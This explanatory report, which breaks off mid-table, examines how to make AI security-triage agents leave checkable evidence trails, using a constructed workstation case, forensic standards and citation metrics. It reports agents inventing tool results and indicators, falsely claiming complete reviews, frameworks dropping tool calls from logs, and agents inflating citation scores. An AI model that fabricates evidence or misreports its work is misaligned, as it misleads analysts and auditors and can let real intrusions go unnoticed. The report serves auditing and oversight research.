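# Requiring checkable evidence trails from AI agents that investigate security incidents

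## What does an AI agent do when it investigates a security alert?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of intrusion. Detection software sends the team alerts, and analysts decide which ones point to a real attack. Several vendors now sell AI agents that take over part of this work. Each agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools that search the organisation's logs. It reads an alert, looks for related activity, decides whether an intrusion took place and writes a report.

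People may close the case or take a machine off the network based on that report, and eventually somebody has to check whether it was right. To do that, they need an evidence trail: the agent's queries, the records those queries returned, the report's references to particular records, and the steps from those records to the conclusion.

### Telemetry, alerts and triage

Computers, network equipment and cloud services keep logs. A log line might show that a user signed in at 08:47, that a program started, or that a laptop connected to an internet address. Security staff call this telemetry and collect it in a security information and event management system (SIEM). A SIEM copies logs from many sources into one store and converts them to a common format, because products use different names for the same field, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing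 SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a government guide, describes these systems in some detail. Analysts search the store using a query language. Each result is a record with its own identifier.

The SIEM also runs detection rules over the logs as they arrive and raises an alert when a rule matches. It covers only the logs that somebody has connected to it. The guide gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and permissions) and so has a blind spot on the other two. A search may therefore return nothing because nothing happened or because nobody collected the relevant log.

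An alert usually contains little information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) reproduces a real one from the SOC of a large university. An internal machine had contacted an outside domain whose name consisted of four common words joined by hyphens. Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach an internal machine from the internet without giving it a public address, use this naming pattern by default. The alert includes a warning that at least one attack group uses these tunnels to control machines, a statement that the cause is unknown, and a request for the SOC to confirm that the traffic is legitimate.

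Triage is the first decision on an alert. The analyst either dismisses the alert as harmless or escalates it for deeper investigation. At the university, an analyst working by hand looks up the outside address in threat-intelligence services, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, matches that machine's temporary network address to a physical device, then finds the device's owner in another system. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. Banstola and colleagues, two of whom worked shifts there as analysts, found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of the time on the judgement itself.

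Human analysts do not reliably give sound explanations for their triage decisions. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC on six cases drawn from that SOC's own alarms. The analysts made the right call in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual root cause. The sample is small and comes from one SOC, but requiring an agent to give a checkable account of its reasoning may demand more than the analysts it assists routinely provide.

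### Why most alerts are harmless, and why the rest matter

The best public count of alerts by cause comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues of the SOC at a US supercomputing centre. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day. Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 of them, or roughly 0.01%. Failed attacks accounted for another 27%. About 49% were benign triggers, meaning the rule had correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity had a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own vulnerability scans. The researchers could not classify the remaining 24%.

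The 0.01% figure overstates how common attacks are, because a single attack, on a badly configured database, produced 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. Another incident, in which somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced one alert on a day with 24,920 others. The centre runs an unusually open network and the data leave out alerts from individual computers, so the proportions will differ elsewhere. But where attacks are anywhere near this rare, dismissing every alert would be correct nearly every time and would miss every attack, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of triage.

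The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. An analyst who receives a wrongly escalated alert loses some time and then closes it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrongly dismissed alert may get no further review, in which case the attack continues undetected. In the paper's tests on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, all five common agent designs dismissed at least 40.4% of attack-related alerts.

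A breach at the British outsourcing company Capita shows what can happen when an alert goes unanswered. According to the *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, a malicious script file landed on an employee's computer at 07:52 on 22 March 2023, and a high-priority alert reached the SOC at 08:00. Capita's target for such alerts was one hour, but the SOC, which had one analyst per shift, took 58 hours to isolate the computer. By 12:21 on the first day, the intruder controlled an administrator account, so cleaning the first machine would no longer have removed them. They went on to take the data of 6.6 million people, and the regulator fined the company £14 million, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

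Nobody at Capita got to that alert in time, which helped the intruder about as much as wrongly dismissing it would have. The regulator concluded that isolating the machine within four hours would probably have prevented the theft. Avoiding such delays is the main argument for automating triage, because few SOCs can hire enough analysts to respond quickly enough.

### What agents change

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. The older method is the playbook, a procedure written in advance for a particular kind of event. Capita's alert came with one, "Runbook 5", for an analyst to follow. Software can also carry out the steps, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or revoking a password. The Australian Signals Directorate calls such products security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms. At the supercomputing centre, a simple automatic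 blocker handled 44.9% of alerts without human involvement. Yang and colleagues counted nearly two in five of those alerts as benign triggers.

More elaborate systems group related alerts or trace chains of cause and effect between events. Tsegai and colleagues argue that these systems, like the playbook, process evidence by a fixed procedure. If the evidence leaves a question open, they do not search for more, whereas an agent can choose its next search based on the last result, much as an analyst does.

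That flexibility makes an agent's work harder to check. A reviewer who has read a playbook knows which steps the software takes for each alert the playbook covers. An agent may take different steps on two similar alerts, and a reviewer can find out which ones it took only if someone recorded that run.

The language model only produces text, so it cannot access the SIEM directly. Instead, it writes a request in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to search for. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then either writes another request or stops and writes its verdict (benign, malicious or uncertain) and a report.

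Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a version with clearly separated steps:

1. A prepared overview query counts the events and alerts in the logs and lists the most frequent signatures and addresses.
2. The model reads the alert and the overview, picks up to four further queries from a menu, may write one of its own, and adds a keyword search of the plain-text logs.
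3. A second call to the model condenses everything found so far into a summary.
4. A third call reads the summary and returns malicious, benign, uncertain or "requires further investigation". The last of these sends the case round the loop once more.

Small models such as GPT-5-mini reached considerably more accurate verdicts with this workflow than without it. However, the third call, which decides the verdict, receives only the summary and none of the log lines. Any error in the summary therefore carries over to the verdict, and a reviewer has to go back to the query results to find it.

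The agent at Banstola and colleagues' university follows a looser pattern, in which the model alternates freely between reasoning and tool calls until it can write up the case. Its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but doesn't change the university's systems. The analyst gets a draft with an assessment, recommendations and supporting evidence, and makes the final decision.

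### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a rule in a company's SIEM matches activity on FIN-22, a workstation in the finance department, at 09:14 on a Tuesday. The machine has run an encoded script, whose commands appear as a string of seemingly meaningless characters. Intruders encode scripts to hide what they do, but administrators' tools also encode them for routine reasons, and the rule matches both. The SIEM stores the alert as record R1 and sends it to an agent.

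The agent first asks for the programs that started on FIN-22 around 09:14. It gets back R2, which records the start of the script, and R3, which shows that a spreadsheet application with an invoice file open launched it. A spreadsheet application has little reason to launch an encoded script, so the agent searches the mail log for the invoice file and finds that it arrived as an attachment at 08:52 (R4). If the company's own software-installation tool had launched the script, a sensible next step would have been to look for a scheduled update, and the case might have ended there as a benign trigger.

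Next the agent asks for network connections from FIN-22. The script contacted an unfamiliar outside address at 09:14 (R5), and the workstation contacted it again at 09:19 and 09:24 (R6 and R7). The agent then searches for other company machines that contacted the address in the past 30 days. The search finds none, and the software stores that empty result as R8. The agent also checks the company's list of approved online services and finds no match for the address (R9). Finally, it looks up the user's sign-ins that day, which all came from FIN-22 (R10).

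The agent concludes that the activity is malicious. It escalates the alert, recommends isolating the workstation, and files a report with eight factual claims. Each claim has one or more evidence pointers, which are references to the specific records meant to support it. The report contains ten pointers in total.

| Claim in the agent's report | Evidence pointers |
|---|---|
| 1. FIN-22 ran an encoded script at 09:14. | R1, R2 |
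| 2. A spreadsheet application launched the script. | R3 |
| 3. The spreadsheet arrived by email at 08:52. | R4 |
| 4. The script contacted an unfamiliar outside address at 09:14. | R5 |
| 5. The workstation contacted the address again at 09:19 and 09:24. | R6, R7 |
| 6. No other company machine had contacted the address in the past 30 days. | R8 |
| 7. The address is not on the company's list of approved services. | R9 |
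| 8. The user's account signed in only from FIN-22 that day. | R10 |

### Why the report is not enough

If the agent had skipped the search across other machines, the model could still have written claim 6. The claim is plausible and fits the rest of the story, and "R8" is the obvious label to put after it. An analyst who had only the report couldn't tell whether the search had run. Claim 6 affects how widely the SOC investigates, so if the search never ran, the SOC could miss a second infected machine.

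Models sometimes report results that no tool returned. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines this problem, mostly in older models, and covers 469 wrong-answer runs of proprietary models in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model wrote its tool request and final answer in a single response. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer contained the result the model predicted. The software was partly responsible, since one model issued tool calls in 61% of runs with it and 93.5% with a different interface.

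A tool can also run and fail. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that, in tests, agents then stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure.

Newer and stronger models still misreport how much they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final response with the log of what the agent had opened. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Claude Fable 5 had the best coverage, reading something from every file in 47 of 100 runs, but it falsely claimed a complete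 review in 39. The agents were reviewing documents and code, so these rates may not carry over to alert investigations. Checking claims against the log is still useful there, because a false claim of a complete review can look the same as a true one.

Banstola and colleagues reviewed 108 tickets that analysts had handled with the university's agent, which ran mostly on GLM-4.7-Flash, a modest model hosted on site. They found one outright fabrication, the clearest case from a working SOC. On an alert about Cloudflare tunnels, the agent listed a specific four-word subdomain as a suspicious indicator, although the name appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. The name had the right format, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst caught the error only by asking the agent where the domain had come from.

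## When can someone else check the agent's evidence?

The analyst caught the invented subdomain by asking the agent where it had come from. A colleague who opens the ticket three months later probably can't do that, and neither can an auditor or a regulator. They have only the records the software kept, so whether they can check the verdict depends on what those records are and who wrote them.

### Explanation, action log and evidence

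An investigation leaves three kinds of material, all of which people often call "the evidence". The first is the agent's explanation, which the model wrote. In the FIN-22 case, it might include "spreadsheet applications rarely launch encoded scripts, so this is probably a malicious attachment". The second is the action log, where the surrounding software records what happened during the run, for example that the agent asked for programs started on FIN-22 around 09:14 and received two records. The third is the telemetry, such as R3, which is the evidence about the intrusion. Monitoring software wrote it before the alert reached the agent.

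An agent can write a convincing explanation without searching for anything, and even a complete log of its actions may record a search in the wrong place. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and sorts the links in a trail by origin. "Instrumented" links, such as the one between a search and the record it returned, come from the software. "Declared" links, including every evidence pointer in the FIN-22 report, come from the agent. "Inferred" links come from a person or another model that later judges whether a record establishes a claim and finds that it does.

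The survey ranks declared links as the weakest. An agent can cite a record that doesn't support its claim or that played no part in its verdict, and it can act on something it never mentions, so its explanation is a poor guide to how the model reached the verdict. This matters less for checking an alert, because R3 shows what launched the script regardless of why the model cited it.

Action logs also have limits. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents that links each model call to its tool calls, permissions and results. The evidence for an operation counts as complete when all the required links are present. According to the paper, complete evidence doesn't imply that the model reasoned soundly or that the database is tamper-proof.

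Models that review these records have trouble telling the agent's claims from independent evidence. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, gave three models the records of coding agents' runs. The models answered questions about each run, quoted the passages behind their answers, and labelled each passage as either corroborated or only the agent's own words. All three overestimated the share of corroborated passages, Claude Sonnet 5 by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek V4 Pro by 46 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 55. Stronger models now exist, and SOC tickets differ from coding runs, but a SOC that has one model review another's tickets could easily run into the same problem.

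### Six tests

Evidence is checkable if someone who took no part in the investigation can run six tests on it. The table applies these tests to the FIN-22 case, with details added or changed where a test requires it.

| Test | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the pointer leads to a record that exists. | Claim 2 cites R3, and the store holds R3. | The report cites R14, but the investigation produced only ten records. |
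| Integrity: nobody has changed the record since collection. | The reviewer's copy of R5 matches the copy the software collected. | Somebody has edited the outside address in the stored copy of R5. |
| Binding: the trail stores the link between identifier and record. | The trail ties "R6" to one particular connection event in the SIEM. | The software numbered its results during the run and then discarded the numbering, so nobody can tell which event was R6. |
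| Support: the record's content establishes the claim. | R3 names the spreadsheet application as the program that launched the script. | The report says the user opened the attachment and cites R4, which shows only that the email arrived. |
| Sufficiency: the cited records together justify the verdict. | The report cites R1 to R9 for its verdict of malicious. | The report cites only R1 and R2, which show an encoded script of a kind that administrators' tools also run. |
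| Trust: the people and programs able to write the record give no reason to doubt it. | R5 comes from the company's firewall, which the intruder couldn't reach. | R10 comes from a log kept on FIN-22, where the intruder has administrator rights. |

Software can test existence, integrity and binding without understanding the case. Support, sufficiency and trust usually take judgement.

An existence check can be a simple text search if the agent has to quote its source. *Holmes* (2026), an agent that investigates attacks that flood a network with traffic, must copy a passage word for word from the evidence it receives. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, though, 4% to 15% of each model's citations quoted a passage that appeared nowhere in the material. The agent also needs to record its searches that find nothing, or claim 6 would have nothing to cite. Tsegai and colleagues' agent stores separate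 types of entry for searches that found records, searches that found none and searches that failed.

A reviewer can check whether a record has changed since it was collected if the software computed a hash of it at that time. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the content, so the reviewer can recompute it and compare. This fails if the same person can replace both the record and the hash, so someone else should hold a copy of the hash. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbot conversations by having both the user and the server sign the history. In the prototype, the extra data increased storage by only 0.9%.

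A hash covers only what the software stored. Tsegai and colleagues' agent trims each search result to the fields the investigation needs, so a reviewer couldn't learn from a hash of the trimmed entry what the missing fields contained. A reviewer also can't use a hash to distinguish a true record from a false one. Dai and colleagues modified the coding agent Aider so that it wrote false records in 28 runs, leaving out a model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 records passed Aider's integrity check.

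*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) offers a workable binding scheme for mobile phone data. The scheme hashes the device's identifier, the file path and the database name, keeps the first eight characters of the hash, and appends the table name and row number. For example, "788492af_messages_42" identifies row 42 of the messages table in a particular WhatsApp database. The identifier encodes the row's location but not its content, so someone could alter the row without changing the identifier. The scheme therefore still needs a separate integrity check.

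The same paper contains an example where binding holds but support fails. The model was asked to clean up an email address from a Snapchat database. It left out two letters of the address in the source row but rated its confidence 10 out of 10. The identifier leads to the right row, but unless the missing letters are a misprint, an investigator using the model's version would search for the wrong account.

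Sufficiency is harder to define. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a precise criterion, though for claims about an agent's conduct rather than about intrusions. Zhao proves that if two histories would leave the same records, and a claim is true in one and false in the other, a rule that never wrongly confirms or rejects a claim must answer "undecidable". R1 and R2 on their own fit a routine software update as well as an attack. The spreadsheet, the emailed invoice and the repeated connections to an address that no other machine had contacted make the update explanation very hard to believe.

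No SOC can rule out every innocent explanation, and how hard it should try depends on what it will do with the verdict. Isolating one workstation for an hour requires less evidence than telling a regulator that somebody stole customer data. The FIN-22 records would not be enough to support a report to the regulator, since none of them shows what data left the machine.

Some fields in a record can be more trustworthy than others. In R4, the mail server wrote the arrival time, but the sender chose the attachment's name. An intruder can plant misleading text in fields the sender controls.

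The agent's own software normally writes the trail, so the trust test applies to the trail too. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting that software. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls the model had made out of its record. It had rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections, and the remaining record looked complete.

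The researchers found these gaps because a separate program had logged the traffic between the model and the agent's software. By comparing that log with the agent's own, they detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In a SOC, the SIEM's log of searches could serve as the second record, provided the agent's software can't write to it.

### What digital forensics already requires

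Investigators who prepare digital evidence for court have long had to satisfy strangers that nobody tampered with it. Their main tool is the chain of custody, a documented history of who held the evidence and what they did with it. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, also known as RFC 3227, list what to document:

- where, when and by whom the evidence was discovered and collected
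- where, when and by whom it was handled or examined
- who had custody of it, for what period, and how they stored it
- when and how it changed hands.

For R5, that history starts before the agent's search. The firewall wrote the log line, the SIEM copied it and converted its fields to the common format, and the agent's software then retrieved it. A trail that begins with the agent's tool call would not show any error in the conversion.

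Brezinski and Killalea also tell investigators to note how far each system's clock differs from standard time. If the clock on the company's mail server ran 30 minutes slow, the invoice logged at 08:52 actually arrived at 09:22, eight minutes after the script started. The agent's account of the attack would then be wrong, even though R4 passed the integrity test.

They advise collecting evidence before analysing it, starting with whatever will disappear first, such as the contents of memory. An agent that chooses each search based on the last result can't follow that order strictly, but its software can at least store each result before the model reads it, as Tsegai and colleagues' software does. Responding to an alert can also destroy evidence. Shutting FIN-22 down would erase its memory, and even disconnecting it from the network might trigger a program that wipes its data.

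*Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), published by the US standards agency NIST as SP 800-86, adds rules for handling evidence that may be needed in legal or disciplinary proceedings. Analysts should compare the hashes of the original and the copy, work only on the copy, and log every step and tool so that others can repeat the collection. If it's unclear whether the evidence will be needed, they should generally preserve it. The guide also recognizes that analysts may have to report that the data allow no conclusion yet, which corresponds to an agent's verdict of "uncertain".

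ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. A repeatable process gives the same result on the same equipment, and a reproducible one gives the same result on different equipment. An agent's searches can meet both requirements while the SIEM still holds the data. The model's choice of searches may not, because two runs on the same alert can use different searches. A reviewer should therefore expect to reproduce the search results, but not necessarily the agent's choice of searches.

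ISO/IEC 27037 doesn't cover analysis, but a companion standard does. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the analysis and interpretation of digital evidence* (2015) calls for records detailed enough for independent scrutiny. All four documents predate AI agents that investigate security incidents. Brezinski and Killalea expect the investigator to be ready to testify about every action taken, perhaps years later. The agent's model may be out of service by then, so the trail has to contain whatever a human investigator would have supplied from notes and memory.

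### What provenance models record

Provenance is the history of how something came to exist. The main general standard for describing it is the World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types: entities (things), activities (events that use or produce things) and agents (people, organisations or software that bear responsibility). In the FIN-22 case, the search for network connections is an activity that used the SIEM's logs and generated records R5, R6 and R7. The AI system is a software agent acting for the SOC, and the report is an entity derived partly from those records. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends the standard to workflows that AI agents steer.

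PROV can show that the agent retrieved R3 before it wrote claim 2, but it has no relation for whether R3 establishes claim 2. Wang and colleagues point out that support and contradiction have no counterpart in PROV, because they depend on comparing the content of two items, while PROV describes how items came about. A provenance graph can therefore be accurate in every link and still end in a wrong verdict. Use alone doesn't establish derivation either, and the standard leaves it to others to decide when derivation holds. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour and never applies it to the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the picture doesn't derive from it.

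### Which claim does each mechanism support?

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what hashes, signatures and similar mechanisms can establish. Each evidence claim includes an event, a property asserted about it, the mechanism supporting that assertion, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat addressed. The table below adapts the entries most relevant to a security investigation.

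| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of a record | The record matches the version that the software hashed. | The software formats records for hashing in a consistent way, and the record still exists. | Whether the content is true or complete |
| Outside timestamp | The hash existed by a certain time. | Reviewers can verify the timestamp independently. | When the event itself happened |
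| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the record. | The key belongs to the named signer and nobody else can use it. | Whether the signer was honest |
| Sequence numbers | The software declared this order of entries. | The software controls the numbering, and reviewers can detect gaps. | Whether one event caused another |
| Logger | The event passed through the logging path. | Nobody can silently bypass the logger. | Whether the logger captured every relevant event |
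| Comparison with expected entries | Somebody checked the log against the policy on what to record. | The list of expected entries doesn't come from the agent's own report. | Events that nobody expected |

Brömme also expresses the comparison with expected entries as a number, coverage, defined as C = M / N. N is the number of entries that a policy requires, and M is how many of them the log contains in validated form. Suppose a SOC requires four searches on every encoded-script alert: the parent program, network connections, other machines and sign-ins. If the agent skips the search of other machines, C is 0.75. But if the software takes N from the trail itself, the skipped search is missing from both M and N, and C is 1. Somebody therefore has to write the list of required entries independently of the trail, and even then a score of 1 shows only that the expected entries are there.

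Brömme presents a conceptual model without testing it on a working system. It still helps readers interpret product descriptions. A vendor that advertises "signed, tamper-proof logs" has addressed integrity and some questions of authorship. None of the mechanisms in the table establishes that R3 supports claim 2 or that nine records suffice for the verdict. A person or another model has to judge both, and Brömme treats an auditing agent's finding as another claim that needs checking.

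### Hard cases

Some of the information agents rely on comes from outside the SIEM. Suppose the agent looks up the address in R5 with an outside reputation service, which gives it a maliciousness score of 85 out of 100. The stored response supports the claim that the service gave that score at that time. It is much weaker evidence that the address is malicious, because the reviewer usually can't see the reports behind the score. The service may revise the score the next day, so the trail needs the original response and its time. A low score is even weaker evidence that an address is safe, since an intruder can rent one that nobody has reported yet. A score can support other records, but it is a poor basis for a verdict on its own.

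The model may also draw on knowledge that no record in the trail contains, for example that a certain family of malware contacts its server every five minutes. *Holmes* forbids this and tells its model to use only facts from the evidence supplied. But no agent can interpret telemetry without some background knowledge, and *Holmes* puts part of it into fixed rules about which traffic patterns rule out which attacks. A reviewer can at least read and dispute those rules. For a SOC agent, a sensible compromise is to require a record for every statement about the incident, and either a published source or a clear label for every general statement about how attacks work.

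Some evidence is local knowledge that isn't in any ticket. An administrator may know, for example, that the finance department is testing a new invoice tool this week. Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to note who was present and what they observed, and to sign and date their notes. A SOC can similarly store the administrator's statement under their name, so a reviewer knows whom to ask. The administrator should enter the statement in a system that the agent can't write to. Zhao describes a constructed case in which an agent's chat interface logs a person's approval of an email. That log entry shows only that the interface recorded a click under someone's account.

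Logs also disappear, usually because the retention period ends. If the trail holds only pointers, a reviewer who follows one to a deleted record can't tell whether the agent invented the record. A stored hash doesn't help, because there is nothing left to compare it with. In another of Zhao's examples, a company loses an hour of its authorisation log while moving data between storage systems, and an auditor finds no approval for an email sent in that hour. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" because the approval may have existed, and counts the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. A SOC can avoid most such cases by copying every cited record into the trail and keeping the copies for as long as someone might dispute the agent's verdict. Those copies will include employees' emails and sign-ins, so privacy rules may limit how long the SOC can keep them.

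## How is the validity of an evidence pointer measured?

A SOC can run the six tests on a single report to decide whether to trust it. To compare two agents, or to notice that one has worsened after an update, the SOC has to score many reports and count the results. Four rates cover most of what it needs: the share of pointers that lead to a record, the share of pointers that support their claim, the share of claims that have support, and the share of the evidence required by the case that is present.

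### Scoring a flawed report

Suppose the agent had filed a worse version of the FIN-22 report, with the same eight claims and still ten pointers. The search across other machines timed out, so the software stored nothing under R8, but claim 6 cites R8 anyway. Claim 1 cites R2 correctly, then cites R4, the mail log entry, where it should have cited the alert. The sign-in search covered only the hours before 09:00, so R10 can't support claim 8, which states that the account signed in only from FIN-22 that day. The SOC requires the same four items as in the earlier coverage example: the parent program, network connections, other machines and sign-ins.

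| Rate | Formula | Flawed FIN-22 report |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | pointers that lead to a stored record ÷ all pointers | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% |
| Pointer support | pointers that support their claim ÷ all pointers | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% |
| Claim support | claims with at least one supporting pointer ÷ all claims | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Required coverage | required items that the cited records establish ÷ all required items | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% |

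Only R8 fails to resolve. R8, R10 and the misplaced R4 all count against pointer support. R2 still supports claim 1, so only claims 6 and 8 lack support. Half the required evidence is missing because nothing else in the report deals with other machines or sign-ins.

The report's verdict of malicious is correct, so an evaluation that compared only verdicts would give it full marks. But both missing items concern how far the intruder got, and without them the SOC could miss a second infected machine.

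Researchers usually call pointer support "citation precision" and claim support "citation recall". *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) measured both in search engines that write their own answers. On average, 74.5% of citations fully supported their statement, and 51.5% of statements had full support. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (2023) instead defines recall as the share of a minimum set of facts that correct citations cover, which is close to required coverage. A report consisting of one well-cited sentence would have 100% recall under the first definition but could have close to 0% under the second, so readers need the formula to interpret a published recall figure.

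### Claims that need several records

Claim 5 says that FIN-22 contacted the address again at 09:19 and 09:24. R6 shows only the earlier contact and R7 only the later one, so neither establishes the claim alone. *Wyvern* (2026), a system for writing cited reports, uses a formula that handles this. Let R be the set of records cited for claim c, and let f(c, R) equal 1 if those records together support the claim and 0 if they don't. A pointer to record r then counts as supporting if

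f(c, R) = 1 and [ f(c, {r}) = 1 or f(c, R without r) = 0 ].

For a cited record r to count, the cited records must together support the claim, and r must either be enough alone or be necessary for that support. R6 and R7 both count, because removing either leaves claim 5 unsupported. The misplaced R4 doesn't count, because R2 supports claim 1 without it.

The formula can give relevant pointers a score of zero when an event repeats. Suppose a judge accepts "FIN-22 contacted the address at regular intervals" when given at least three evenly spaced contacts, and the agent cites four. No single record is enough to support the claim, and removing any one record still leaves enough. All four pointers therefore score zero, although the claim has more support than it needs. An evaluator who uses this formula should treat such groups of records as one item.

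Another approach is to work out in advance which combinations of records would be enough to support a finding. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for 56 reconstructed attacks. In one attack, a log entry shows that a process created a malicious file but gives only the process's identifier, while another entry links that identifier to a program. An agent gets credit for identifying the program only if its report cites both. With all logs available, 70.1% of the attack actions needed at least two records, and 63.4% had more than one sufficient combination. GPT-5.5 covered 41.4% of the actions when credit required a sufficient combination, and 50.7% when any one relevant record earned credit.

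The benchmark pools the citations from all the activities in a report before checking them, so an agent can't change its score by splitting or merging claims, but a record attached to the wrong claim still earns credit. The main score therefore measures how well the report covers the required evidence, and gives little indication of whether the record behind a particular pointer supports its claim.

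### Raising the rates without better evidence

Resolution is the easiest rate to inflate. An agent can attach R1, the alert, to every claim, since the alert always exists. The software can also delete broken pointers before anyone counts them. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reconstructing attacks from logs, removes citations to records the agent never retrieved and drops any step left without a citation, so every pointer in the final output resolves. This sensibly protects the reader, but it hides how often the model invents references, so a SOC should also ask how many pointers were deleted.

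An agent can raise pointer support and claim support by claiming very little. If the flawed report contained only claim 2, that the spreadsheet application launched the script, it would score 100% on pointer support, claim support and resolution. Its required coverage would fall to 25%, because it would address only the parent program. An agent can get much the same effect by rewording the alert in several sentences that each cite R1.

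Splitting a claim can also raise the score without any new evidence. Dividing claim 5 into one sentence about 09:19 and another about 09:24 raises claim support from six out of eight (75%) to seven out of nine (78%). The way a model formats its answer can change the number of claims too. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer medical questions and back each claim with a quotation. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 792 sentences, but only 345 counted as claims, partly because it often put the evidence in the sentence itself, which left little to check once the software had removed the citations. An evaluator should set the rule for what counts as a claim before seeing any reports.

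Citing many records can raise claim support and required coverage, since one of them may be the right one. For example, Wang and colleagues ran one model, MiniMax-M3, on their benchmark in four agent frameworks (the software that runs the tools and manages the investigation). Ref-ReAct had the highest coverage, at 32.3%, against 29.6% for Codex, but it cited 15.0 records for each action it covered, while Codex cited 7.1. When Wang and colleagues randomly cut the citations for each case to the same number in every framework, Codex scored 20.7% and Ref-ReAct 14.2%.

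Volume alone doesn't earn a high score, though. If Codex had cited the same number of records at random from its search results, it would have covered about 2% of the actions. Padding also lowers pointer support and gives the reviewer more records to open. The rates work best together, since required coverage falls when an agent says too little. As with Brömme's coverage score, the list of required items can't come from the agent.

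### When a correct answer is a guess

The flawed report reached the right verdict with half the required evidence missing. A single pointer can also be correct without evidence to support it. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often models name the right source for a citation when nothing they have been given shows what the citation refers to.

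The researchers used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing agents against prompt injection (text in a model's input data that the model treats as an instruction). The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, an agent had to briefly describe its action and list the inputs it relied on, using identifiers such as "in-3". The researchers applied a fixed rule to 96 runs to pick one action and one value from each, such as the account number in a transfer. The rule produced a usable case in 64 runs.

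Two other models then acted as investigators: GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with their reasoning modes switched off. They answered three questions about each value:

- Did it appear in the user's own request?
- Which earlier records contained it?
- Which of those records did the agent cite?

Only the last question can require knowing which record an identifier refers to. In one case, an agent read a bill and stored the result as "act-01.result". It then sent money to the account number on the bill and gave "in-3" as its basis. Sonnet received the tool log and the agent's account of its actions, and answered that the agent had cited act-01.result. This was a natural guess because the bill contained the account number, and it was correct. But nothing Sonnet had received showed that in-3 referred to the bill, so the justified answer was that the evidence didn't settle the question.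 When the researchers added a table linking in-3 to act-01.result, Sonnet gave the same answer, and this time the evidence supported it.

A single accuracy figure can't separate those two answers, so Yun and colleagues used several scores:

- Agreement with the full record: the answer matches the complete log, including parts the reader didn't see.
- Grounded answer: the answer is exactly what the supplied evidence justifies, which may be "can't tell".
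- Justified abstention: a grounded answer that declines to name a source because the evidence is insufficient.
- Unsupported assertion: a definite answer or a cited source that the supplied evidence can't back up.

The number of supported definite answers is the number of grounded answers minus the number of justified abstentions. Sonnet's answer in the in-3 case agreed with the full record both with and without the table, but it was an unsupported assertion without the table and grounded with it.

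The table mattered in 28 of the 64 cases. In the other 36, the agent had listed no basis, or the supplied evidence already showed that no cited record could contain the value. The results for those 28 cases, using the original identifiers, were as follows.

| Reader | Binding table | Justified abstentions | Supported definite answers | Unsupported assertions | Unsupported but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
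| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
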